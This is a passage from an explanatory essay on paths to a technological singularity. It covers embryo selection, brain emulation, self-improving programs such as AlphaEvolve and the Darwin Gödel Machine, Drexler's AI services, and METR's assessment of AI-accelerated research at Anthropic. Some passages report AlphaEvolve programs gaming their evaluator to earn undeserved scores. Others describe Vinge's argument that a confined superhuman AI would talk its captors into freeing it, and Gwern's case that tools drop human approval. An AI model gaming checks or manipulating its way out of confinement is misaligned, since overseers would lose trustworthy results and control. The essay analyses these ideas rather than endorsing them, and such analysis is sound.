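Good's geniuses would have been bred by choosing the parents, but fertility clinics can choose among embryos. In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each and add up thousands of small genetic effects into a "polygenic score" for a trait such as intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. The standard deviation of IQ among children of the same parents is typically 7 to 11 points, and they used a cautious 7.5. The highest of ten random values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos should beat a random one by 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) takes this figure from their table.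 Each additional embryo adds less, and the best of a hundred would gain only about 19 points.

This calculation assumes that the score predicts the differences perfectly. If it is imperfect, the gain shrinks to

$$\text{gain} = 1.54 \times r \times \sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation among siblings and r is the correlation between their scores and their IQs.

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, released a new score in September 2026. Choosing the best of ten embryos with it gains about 7 points, by the company's figures in Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The advertised 14 points is the gap between the best embryo and the worst. The company says its score accounts for 19 percent of the variance between siblings, an r of about 0.44. The formula then gives 7.1 points if σ is 10.6, so the company's figures are at least consistent with each other, but it gives 5 points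 if σ is 7.5.

Other estimates for ten embryos are lower or are upper bounds. A 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain at about 3 points with the scores available then. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gave 6 as an upper bound. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated an upper bound of 9 for scores built from common genetic variants.

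One reason for caution is that scores partly reflect the family a child grows up in. According to UC Davis, a score for years of education accounts for about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5 percent among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. Embryos from the same couple are siblings, so the 5 percent figure is the relevant one. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, but all of them had European ancestry. The "IQ" it predicts is a score on one verbal and numerical reasoning test, and the company adjusted the 19 percent upwards to allow for that test's unreliability.

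The embryo with the highest score is also usually not the brightest, even if choosing by score can raise intelligence on average. In September the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could identify the brightest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening, even for disease.

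Some parents use such screening anyway. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that hundreds of children had been born after it by 2025, and that a full cycle cost $50,000 to $200,000. The oldest known were a little over five, so nobody can yet compare the predictions with the children's adult intelligence.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

If the 7-point advantage is real and the spread of scores stays the same, a child with it is about four times as likely as other children to have an IQ above 145. But if one child in a hundred has the advantage, the number of people above 145 rises by only about 3 percent. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

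For the improvement to compound, the selected children have to become scientists and find better ways of selecting children. That takes 25 or 30 years, and no amount of money shortens it much, so the generation time sets the pace, as it does for human population growth. Even if each generation of scientists doubled the gain, from 7 points to 14 to 28, the total would reach 49 points only when the third generation grew up, about eighty years from now.

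Shulman and Bostrom described a way around part of the delay, called iterated embryo selection:

1. Choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm into new embryos.
4. Repeat, and let only the last round of embryos develop into children.

Ten rounds at 7 points each would add 70 points in about five years if the gains simply added up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* mentions gains of several standard deviations and a possible path to superintelligence. The actual gain would be smaller than the simple sum because each round uses up some of the genetic variation, and inbreeding would be a danger without many donors. Researchers have also tested the score only on ordinary people, so nobody knows whether variants that each add a point in someone who has a few of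 them would still do so in someone who has nearly all of them.

No one has carried out the second step in people either, though a startup called Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. Even if every step worked, iterated selection could produce one very large jump, but the children would have to grow up and finish school before they could do research.

### Copying a brain

A computer copy of an adult would skip childhood. Hanson described how to make one, and how it would affect the economy, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The method, called whole brain emulation, starts with a scan of one person's brain that is detailed enough to show the type and position of every part of every neuron. Researchers then add a model of how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the combined model on a computer. If the scan and the models are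 good enough, the emulation responds as the original person would. Researchers would need to understand how the parts of neurons work, but not how the mind works.

The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, in Hanson's estimate, but the first copy of it might cost only millions and the millionth a few thousand or less. Skilled human labour, which has always been scarce, would become something a factory could turn out. He gave three reasons why growth would then speed up:

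- A factory can make a worker far faster than parents and schools can.
- The price of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so workers would keep getting cheaper.
- A bigger computing industry would improve computers faster still.

None of this requires any mind to become smarter.

Hanson used history to guess how fast the economy would grow. He estimated that it doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He wrote that another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by his own ratios for the earlier jumps, 60 and 250, gives about three months and three weeks respectively. Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and his economic reasoning is the stronger part of his case.

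### A reinvestment example

Suppose a copy costs $50,000, including the computer it runs on, and earns $100,000 a year. Electricity, repairs and rent take $40,000 of that, and the remaining $60,000 buys 1.2 more copies. If the owners reinvest all of this profit as it comes in, the number of copies doubles about every seven months.

People do not multiply this way, because raising a worker takes twenty years and the investor would not own the worker's earnings. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) drew a similar distinction between two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to spend limits how much they invest. Returns in the fast mode are so high that investment is limited only by how much wealth exists.

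The seven-month figure will not last, because millions of new workers would compete for the same jobs. The next table shows how it changes with earnings and costs.

| | Price of a copy | Yearly running cost | Yearly earnings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | 7 months |
| Earnings halve | $50,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | 3½ years |
| Earnings and costs halve | $25,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | 7 months |
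| Earnings halve, costs fall by four-fifths | $10,000 | $8,000 | $50,000 | 2 months |

All the figures are invented, but they illustrate what runaway growth would need. If the copies' costs fall only as fast as their earnings, growth is very fast but steady. Growth accelerates only while the copies drive down their own costs faster than their pay. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected a burst of accelerating growth followed by a new steady rate, because innovators would make the easy improvements first. He added that a still faster mode of growth, or the final limits to growth, might arrive within a few years.

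### Would the copies also get smarter?

Yudkowsky called this scenario "more of the same but faster", and neither Good's explosion nor Vinge's horizon. He also thought Hanson had left out the important part, upgrading the minds themselves. Hanson assumed that engineers would make emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient while keeping them sane. Yudkowsky replied that anyone able to do that would understand the software well enough to make the upgrades too.

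Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably copy far more detail than it needed, so most of the savings would come from leaving things out. That seems fair, since learning which chemistry a simulation can ignore is far from knowing how to improve a mind. Yudkowsky himself listed the difficulty of modifying a brain without superhuman intelligence as a drawback of emulations.

Shulman had a different argument, in which the copies are the engineers. Once an emulation costs less to run than an engineer's salary, a project can copy its best engineers and set them to improving emulations. He let s be the research done so far, measured in years of one researcher's work, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

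$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

because research accumulates at the rate at which researchers work, and e rises as research makes emulations cheaper. Shulman held that with enough hardware the result would be an immediate explosion.

His equation does not quite support that. Multiplying h by ten makes everything happen ten times sooner but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If each improvement is so much harder than the last that progress slows down on a small computer, it also slows down on a large one. He does show how big the initial jump could be, since a project with thousands of engineers could soon have millions. Even if researchers get in one another's way as much as Ord estimates for AI agents, with λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many of them would together make progress about 63 times as fast.

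Shulman also asked whether a million fast copies of someone like von Neumann could really fail to write a superhuman AI from scratch. If they succeeded, copied people would have built Good's ultraintelligent machine, and the later steps would depend on AI after all.

All of this is still theoretical. Hanson's article cites a model of some 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, finished in 2006, and a less detailed simulation of 8 million neurons. In 2024 an international consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has around 86 billion. A wiring diagram provides only the scan, and copying a brain also requires models of how each part behaves, which Hanson expected to take longest. He guessed that copying a brain was the best chance of getting advanced machine intelligence within a century, but progress in programs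 that don't copy anyone's brain has since made that guess out of date.

### What the tests show

| Route | What exists in 2026 | Superhuman test, in principle | Runaway test, in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People joined to computers | Widely used tools | Only while the person still adds something | No, the human part does not improve |
| Selected embryos | A few hundred children | Perhaps, after many rounds of selection | Possibly, over centuries |
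| Copied minds | Parts of animal brains | Depends on whether speed counts | Yes, while costs fall faster than pay |

For a few years, freestyle teams, which combined people and chess programs, may have been the best chess players of any kind. This is the closest Vinge's third route has come to superhuman thought, but it was limited to one game and depended on programs that other people wrote. Children selected as embryos for higher intelligence should fall well within the ordinary human range.

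Copied minds are the hardest to judge, because a copy is no more intelligent than the original. But a copy running a thousand times faster would do a century's thinking in about five weeks, and Vinge and Chalmers disagree on whether that speed would make it superhuman. It is also unclear whether copied minds count as self-improving AI. Emulated engineers who made emulations cheaper would be programs improving their own kind of program, but Yudkowsky classed emulations as modified humans, not AI.

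Neither chess teams nor embryo screening has made forecasts of wages or elections less reliable. An emulation economy probably would, although Hanson thought ordinary economics could still describe it. He predicted that the wealth of people who owned land or businesses supplying the machines would grow about as fast as the economy. Wages might rise if some jobs still needed people, but if machines could do every job, wages would fall too low for most people to live on. He also calculated that billions of tiny robot workers might fit in the volume of a skyscraper. Demographic and polling models would work less well, because demographers rely on people taking decades to grow up and pollsters rely on voters being unable to copy themselves before an election.

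## Programs that improve themselves within fixed limits

Programs that improve parts of themselves have existed since at least the 1980s. The best-known ones are all limited in the tasks they do, the parts of themselves they can change, or their authority to put changes into effect. Whether self-improvement within such limits would be enough for a singularity is a separate question from whether a singularity requires self-improving programs at all.

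### Three kinds of limit

Each kind of limit holds a program back in a different way.

- **Task.** A program that learns by playing a board game against itself can become superhuman at the game and remain useless at everything else.
- **Changeable parts.** The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, rewrites the code around a language model but cannot alter the model.
- **Authority.** *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a deployed system for analysing data through conversation. Software revises the system's instructions and skills, but each new version has to get through a fixed test and a release check.

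A limit on authority mainly affects the generation time. Suppose people need a week to approve each change, and each change makes a program 5 percent better. After a year the program is nearly 13 times as good, but its doubling time stays at about 14 weeks, so it fails the runaway test. It could pass for a while if the percentage gain rose each week.

The Sports Agent system did not show that pattern. Its score rose from 78.2 to 89.5 over the first 19 versions but was no higher by version 30, at 89.0, although a score that high leaves little room to improve.

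### A compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to a self-optimising compiler, which works on its own source code and gets faster only once. Suppose the first working copy takes 60 seconds to compile that source and produces a faster copy that takes 40 seconds. If the faster copy compiles the source again, it follows the same instructions and produces the same machine code, so the third copy and every later one also take 40 seconds.

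In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky pointed out an exception. Some compilers search for improvements until their time runs out, so a faster copy can search further. Say the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster. The next pass gets 20 percent more searching done and finds a fifth as much again, which brings the total to 24 percent. The pass after that brings it to 24.8 percent. The total approaches

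$$\frac{0.20}{1-k} = \frac{0.20}{1-0.2} = 25\%$$

where k is the size of each gain compared with the one before. If k were 0.9, the same first step would eventually make the compiler three times as fast. Only with a k of 1 or more would the gains add up without limit.

### EURISKO

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could change much more of itself. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of its heuristics suggested new heuristics and could also revise themselves. For example, it moved from investigating extreme cases to investigating cases close to the extremes. Most of the intellectual effort went into writing the rules in a form that changes did not usually break.

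Lenat used EURISKO to design computer circuits and fleets for the war game Traveller. EURISKO became the game's champion without having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful changes to make, even though Lenat helped by pruning bad heuristics.

Yudkowsky explained this by saying that EURISKO made its changes almost blindly or by simple rules, without deeper knowledge of where better heuristics might lie. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory, which Hanson found plausible. That theory led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge. On either account, EURISKO already had enough freedom to rewrite itself.

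Yudkowsky predicted from such cases that once a program's output feeds back into its own design, progress should either stop early or explode. He argued that anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Under the power law, however, a wide range of exponents, from 0 to 1, gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. His claim that an early self-improving program would stall unless people kept pushing it along is better supported, since it describes most of the systems built since.

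### AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's game-playing programs had a much stronger self-improvement loop. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games. It played itself millions of times and within days could beat the versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the best human players. Later that year, AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips.

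The method combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network proposes moves and estimates who will win. The search program uses the network to examine many continuations, which gives better moves than the network proposes on its own. Training then adjusts the network to match the search results. This makes the next search stronger, and that search gives the network better moves to learn from.

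AlphaZero improved greatly without a human teacher, but this kind of self-improvement does not start Good's chain, because getting better at chess does not make a program better at designing chess programs. AlphaZero could not change its learning method, its search procedure or the size of its network, and its rating rose steeply at first and then flattened. It also relied on the rules of the game to determine who had won, and few research questions have answers that can be checked so easily.

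### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, works on any problem for which people can write an automatic judge. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database.
2. It asks language models to suggest changes to them.
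3. It runs the changed programs through the evaluator.
4. It puts the best ones back in the database.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

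AlphaEvolve's work on Google's own computers is more relevant to runaway self-improvement. It discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important routine in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a loop in which a system speeds up the making of its own successor.

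But the loop is weak. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, including two months of training. Cutting training time by 1 percent would finish the model about 14 hours sooner. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said feedback into the next version took months.

A year later, engineers were regularly using the system in designing the company's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's cache (a small store of fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. Google has sold general access to AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

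### Amdahl's law

The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s. If a part that takes up a fraction p of the total time becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. Making the Gemini routine 1.23 times as fast saved about 19 percent of its running time. Since this shortened training by 1 percent, the routine must have taken up about 5 percent of the total. If AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would still have taken about 95 percent as long.

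The same arithmetic applies to research. A project might take 100 days, of which people spend 50 writing code, 30 waiting for experiments, and 20 deciding what to try and judging the results.

| What becomes faster | Code | Experiments | Deciding and judging | Total days | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1× |
| Code, 10 times | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 1.8× |
| Code, instantaneous | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 2× |
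| Code and experiments, 10 times | 5 | 3 | 20 | 28 | 3.6× |
| All three, 10 times | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10× |

A perfect coding tool would only double the project's speed. In the fourth row, deciding and judging take up 71 percent of the remaining time, so further improvements to the other tools would hardly matter.

People who use AlphaEvolve have found that much of their work is in the steps it does not automate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out how to express their goals so that the system would produce valid solutions. AlphaEvolve cannot change the scoring function, but some of its programs got undeserved high scores, for example by returning an unexpected type of data.

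*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar experience with AlphaEvolve, which in one job tried about 2,500 designs for probes, small programs that read a language model's internal activity. Before such a job, the researchers would design the test environment, do a small trial run and find out why results on separate data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising. During the larger run, they would have to fix new bottlenecks.

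### Rewriting the code around a fixed model

AlphaEvolve mostly improves other programs, but the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

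The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the records of its own failed tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system then chooses another agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Keeping weaker agents helps because some of them lead to better ones later. The ancestors of the best final agent include two versions that scored worse than their parents.

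After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The agents had learned to view files by line, make more precise edits and attempt a task several times before choosing the best answer. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. The difference is good evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

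The run is not evidence of acceleration. It took about two weeks with two agents in progress at a time, or roughly eight hours per agent, and nothing in the design makes later rounds shorter. The language model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive did not change. Zhang and colleagues also tried the final agent's code with other models.

| Language model | Tasks solved with the starting code | With the evolved code |
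|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved code helped every model, so the system had not just adapted to one model's quirks. But with that code fixed, switching models changed the result by more than 26 points, almost as much as the entire two-week run did. A better model has to come from outside the system, and under the runaway test the resulting gain counts as the work of the company that trained it.

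Systems of this kind scored much higher in 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7 percent for the Huxley–Gödel Machine on a 60-task SWE-bench set, and 78.3 percent for another system that used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Huxley–Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The two systems used different models, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from better self-improvement. With only 60 tasks, chance alone could also move a score by about ten points either way.

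The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the same approach to model training in 2026. An AI agent repeatedly changed the code that trains a small language model, ran it for a few minutes and kept the changes that helped. Ord cites these experiments as an early example of recursive self-improvement, a term he uses broadly enough to include cases where people do nearly all the work or where the gains soon stop. By that standard recursive self-improvement has already happened, but this is weak evidence about whether a singularity will follow. The Darwin Gödel Machine also fits Ord's expectation that changes to the software around a model will quickly stop producing gains if nothing else changes.

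### Does lasting improvement need self-reference?

One explanation for why these loops stall is that the programs do not know themselves well enough. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, developed this idea into a mathematical argument:

1. Von Neumann observed that simple machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above some threshold of complexity a machine can build its equal or better. His design for a self-copying machine contains a complete description of itself, which it both follows and copies.
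2. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that programs can do something similar. For any procedure f that always turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). So a program can work on its own full source code without anyone supplying a copy.
3. Let f simulate a program for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write an improved version. By Kleene's theorem, some program does all this to itself.
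4. Only a system with this structure can keep improving itself without human help. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call this the introspection threshold and present it as a conjecture.

They also prove the narrower result that a finite, self-contained program able to deliberately change any part of itself must contain a description of itself and a means of reading that description. They do not claim that such a program would keep getting better, or that the theorem alone shows today's language models to be below the threshold.

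Language models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make their reasoning worse. A model also cannot normally read or edit its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models have only fragments of self-knowledge.

Older cases suggest that a program's ability to work on itself is not enough for continued improvement. A compiler that compiles itself can work on all of its own source code, but it improves only once. EURISKO could revise even the rules it used to revise rules, and it also stalled.

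It doesn't seem necessary either. Natural selection produced human intelligence from much simpler brains. Living things carry a description of themselves in their DNA, as von Neumann's design requires, but no animal simulated its own brain to find a better one. Variation and testing were enough, though extremely slow. Good's machine needs to understand how to design its successor, which may work on different principles.

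The theorem also excludes the most likely case, because it covers only self-contained programs. An AI company keeps its models' code and weights on ordinary computers, where another program can read, copy and test them. A complete description of each model therefore exists, even if no model holds its own description in working memory. A good self-model might still save a lot of trial and error, but the argument does not show that progress would stop without one.

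### Drexler's AI services

If one program can improve another, perhaps no program has to improve itself. The engineer Eric Drexler argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites its own mind. He pointed out that software developers build systems that provide services, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Each service has a definite task and limited time and computing power.

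AI research also consists of tasks, including preparing data, proposing designs, writing code, and training and testing models. Developers can build AI services to automate these one by one. Each new service speeds up work on the others, until AI does most of the work of improving AI. No service needs to modify itself or have any goal beyond its current job. Drexler thought a collection of such services could become generally intelligent, because it could develop a new service for almost any task people wanted done.

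AlphaEvolve is close to what he described. It improves chips, schedules and training routines when engineers ask it to, but does not start projects on its own. Scientific American quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic describing the present stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". That description fits a growing set of tools at least as well as it fits a single self-improving program.

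Although Amdahl's law limits the speedup from any one tool, it favours a network of tools. When one step becomes fast, the slowest remaining step takes up a larger share of the time, so developers gain more by automating it next. But the last row of the research table requires a service that decides what to try and judges the results. Drexler's case depends on whether bounded services can do that work or people must keep doing it.

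Drexler's network would still involve recursive self-improvement in the wider sense. If its services build better versions of one another, the network as a whole produces its own successors. Drexler shows only that a self-improving agent, which is what many people mean by self-improving AI, is unnecessary.

### Would the tools remain tools?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that an ultraintelligent machine like the one Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also doubted that its owners could keep it confined. If captors who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in a house, he argued, you would eventually give them helpful advice that also set you free.

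This objection is strong against relying on a single superhuman mind with goals of its own, but weaker against thousands of separate services, most of which would stop when their task was done and remember nothing about it. A service that improves compilers may be superhuman at that job and have no plans for the people who control it. Vinge's objection becomes relevant again if some of the tasks are very broad. Planning a year of research, for example, requires knowledge of many fields, memory of earlier results and the ability to pursue a distant goal. A service that could do this well would look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

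Competition might also remove the limits. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a system allowed to act will usually beat one that only gives advice. The first does not have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it can choose which experiments and data it will learn most from. If approval takes a week and the tool needs only an hour, a company that drops the approval can complete far more loops than rivals that keep it. Drexler could reply that companies also want products that do what customers ask, and that a narrow service is easier to test. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how much harm mistakes cause.

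The research shows that people may quickly relax a limit. Zhang and colleagues kept their model frozen largely because training one is expensive and complicated. They suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training code and the rules for managing the archive. They also consider keeping one part unmodifiable so that it can halt the rest. Their safeguards included isolated environments, time limits and a record of every change.

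How well a limit holds depends partly on whether it is inside or outside the program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that if a program can change all its own code, no rule written into that code is guaranteed to survive, so any rule meant to last has to be enforced from outside. That seems right, but an outside limit can still fail if it measures the wrong thing. AlphaEvolve could not change its evaluator, yet some programs earned high scores without doing the intended task.

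### Applying the tests to one tool and to many

| Test | One bounded tool | A network of bounded tools |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | No, if its task is narrow | Possible, if its services cover intellectual work in general |
| Runaway | None has passed so far | Possible, if they cover every slow step in research |
| Prediction | No | Possible, if they replace people across the economy |

AlphaZero is the clearest example of superhuman ability that fails the superhuman test, because it plays three board games better than any human but can do nothing else. A network of services could in principle pass if it could quickly create a good service for any new problem. Like a company, it would still have to handle problems that nobody knows how to divide into smaller ones, but it would have an advantage because one of its services could be better than any human at producing deep ideas in a particular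 field.

No one has shown that any single tool's improvements keep making its next ones come sooner. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to a closed loop of self-improvement, but its fixed language model limits how much it can improve.

A network of services would produce a runaway under the same condition as any automated research, which is that extra workers speed up progress more than harder problems slow it down. The equation behind that condition is the same for one agent running many copies of itself and for many services that each do part of the work. In this model, then, a runaway does not require a self-improving agent. But the services would have to do all the work that people now do, including judging the results.

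AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve have not made wages or elections harder to forecast. A network that could do nearly all intellectual work would probably make wages and employment harder to forecast even without runaway self-improvement, because forecasters assume that employers need people.

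## AI companies using their models to build the next ones

The large AI companies come closest to Drexler's network of AI services, because their main product is also becoming their main research tool. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published figures on how much of its work its Claude models do and, in 2026, let outside evaluators examine its internal data.

### Who does the work

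Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its programs in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was a few percent before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The gap between code and releases in open-source software suggests the same.

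In open-source projects, human review held back the extra code. Anthropic has automated part of that step by having a copy of Claude read proposed changes before they go in. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs.

Claude is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

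In another experiment, a group of Claude agents had to find their own method for getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0 percent is the weak supervisor's performance alone and 100 percent is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

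Anthropic has also tried to measure its models' judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, gave several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. This shows progress between models, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because the test included only moments when they had gone wrong.

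People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust, but that is changing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish in early 2026, and by August it did about a quarter under human supervision.

Anthropic has to pay for the computers Claude uses. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, while revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. In November the company planned share sales worth up to $90.4 billion, including $26 billion from partners such as Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

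People also decide whether the loop continues. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, and that OpenAI is working towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028. Anthropic may be less willing to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

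### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

More code and faster experiments would matter little for a singularity if better models did not arrive sooner. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to examine whether better models were arriving sooner, and published what the company allowed it to in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team studied internal test scores, computing power used for training, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

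The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three recent models the company had not released. From October 2025 the line is nearly twice as steep as before, though the steepness depends on how one draws the line.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
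|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
| Ord, allowing for one unusually large model | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility when Mythos Preview appeared, and suggested that later models might return to a slower pace.

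After a one-off jump, progress should return to its earlier pace, and the unreleased models help test whether it did. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule that out. Three models over a few months is limited evidence, but it favours a lasting change of pace over a single jump.

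METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, but it attributes most of the acceleration that remained a year later, perhaps 80 percent, to AI. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI it would progress at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

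Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

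Anthropic seems to have understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though a company about to sell shares has a motive to exaggerate its progress. It has set itself a threshold at which AI research speeds up enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning line. METR also said that the public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has reached the threshold, 80,000 Hours reports.

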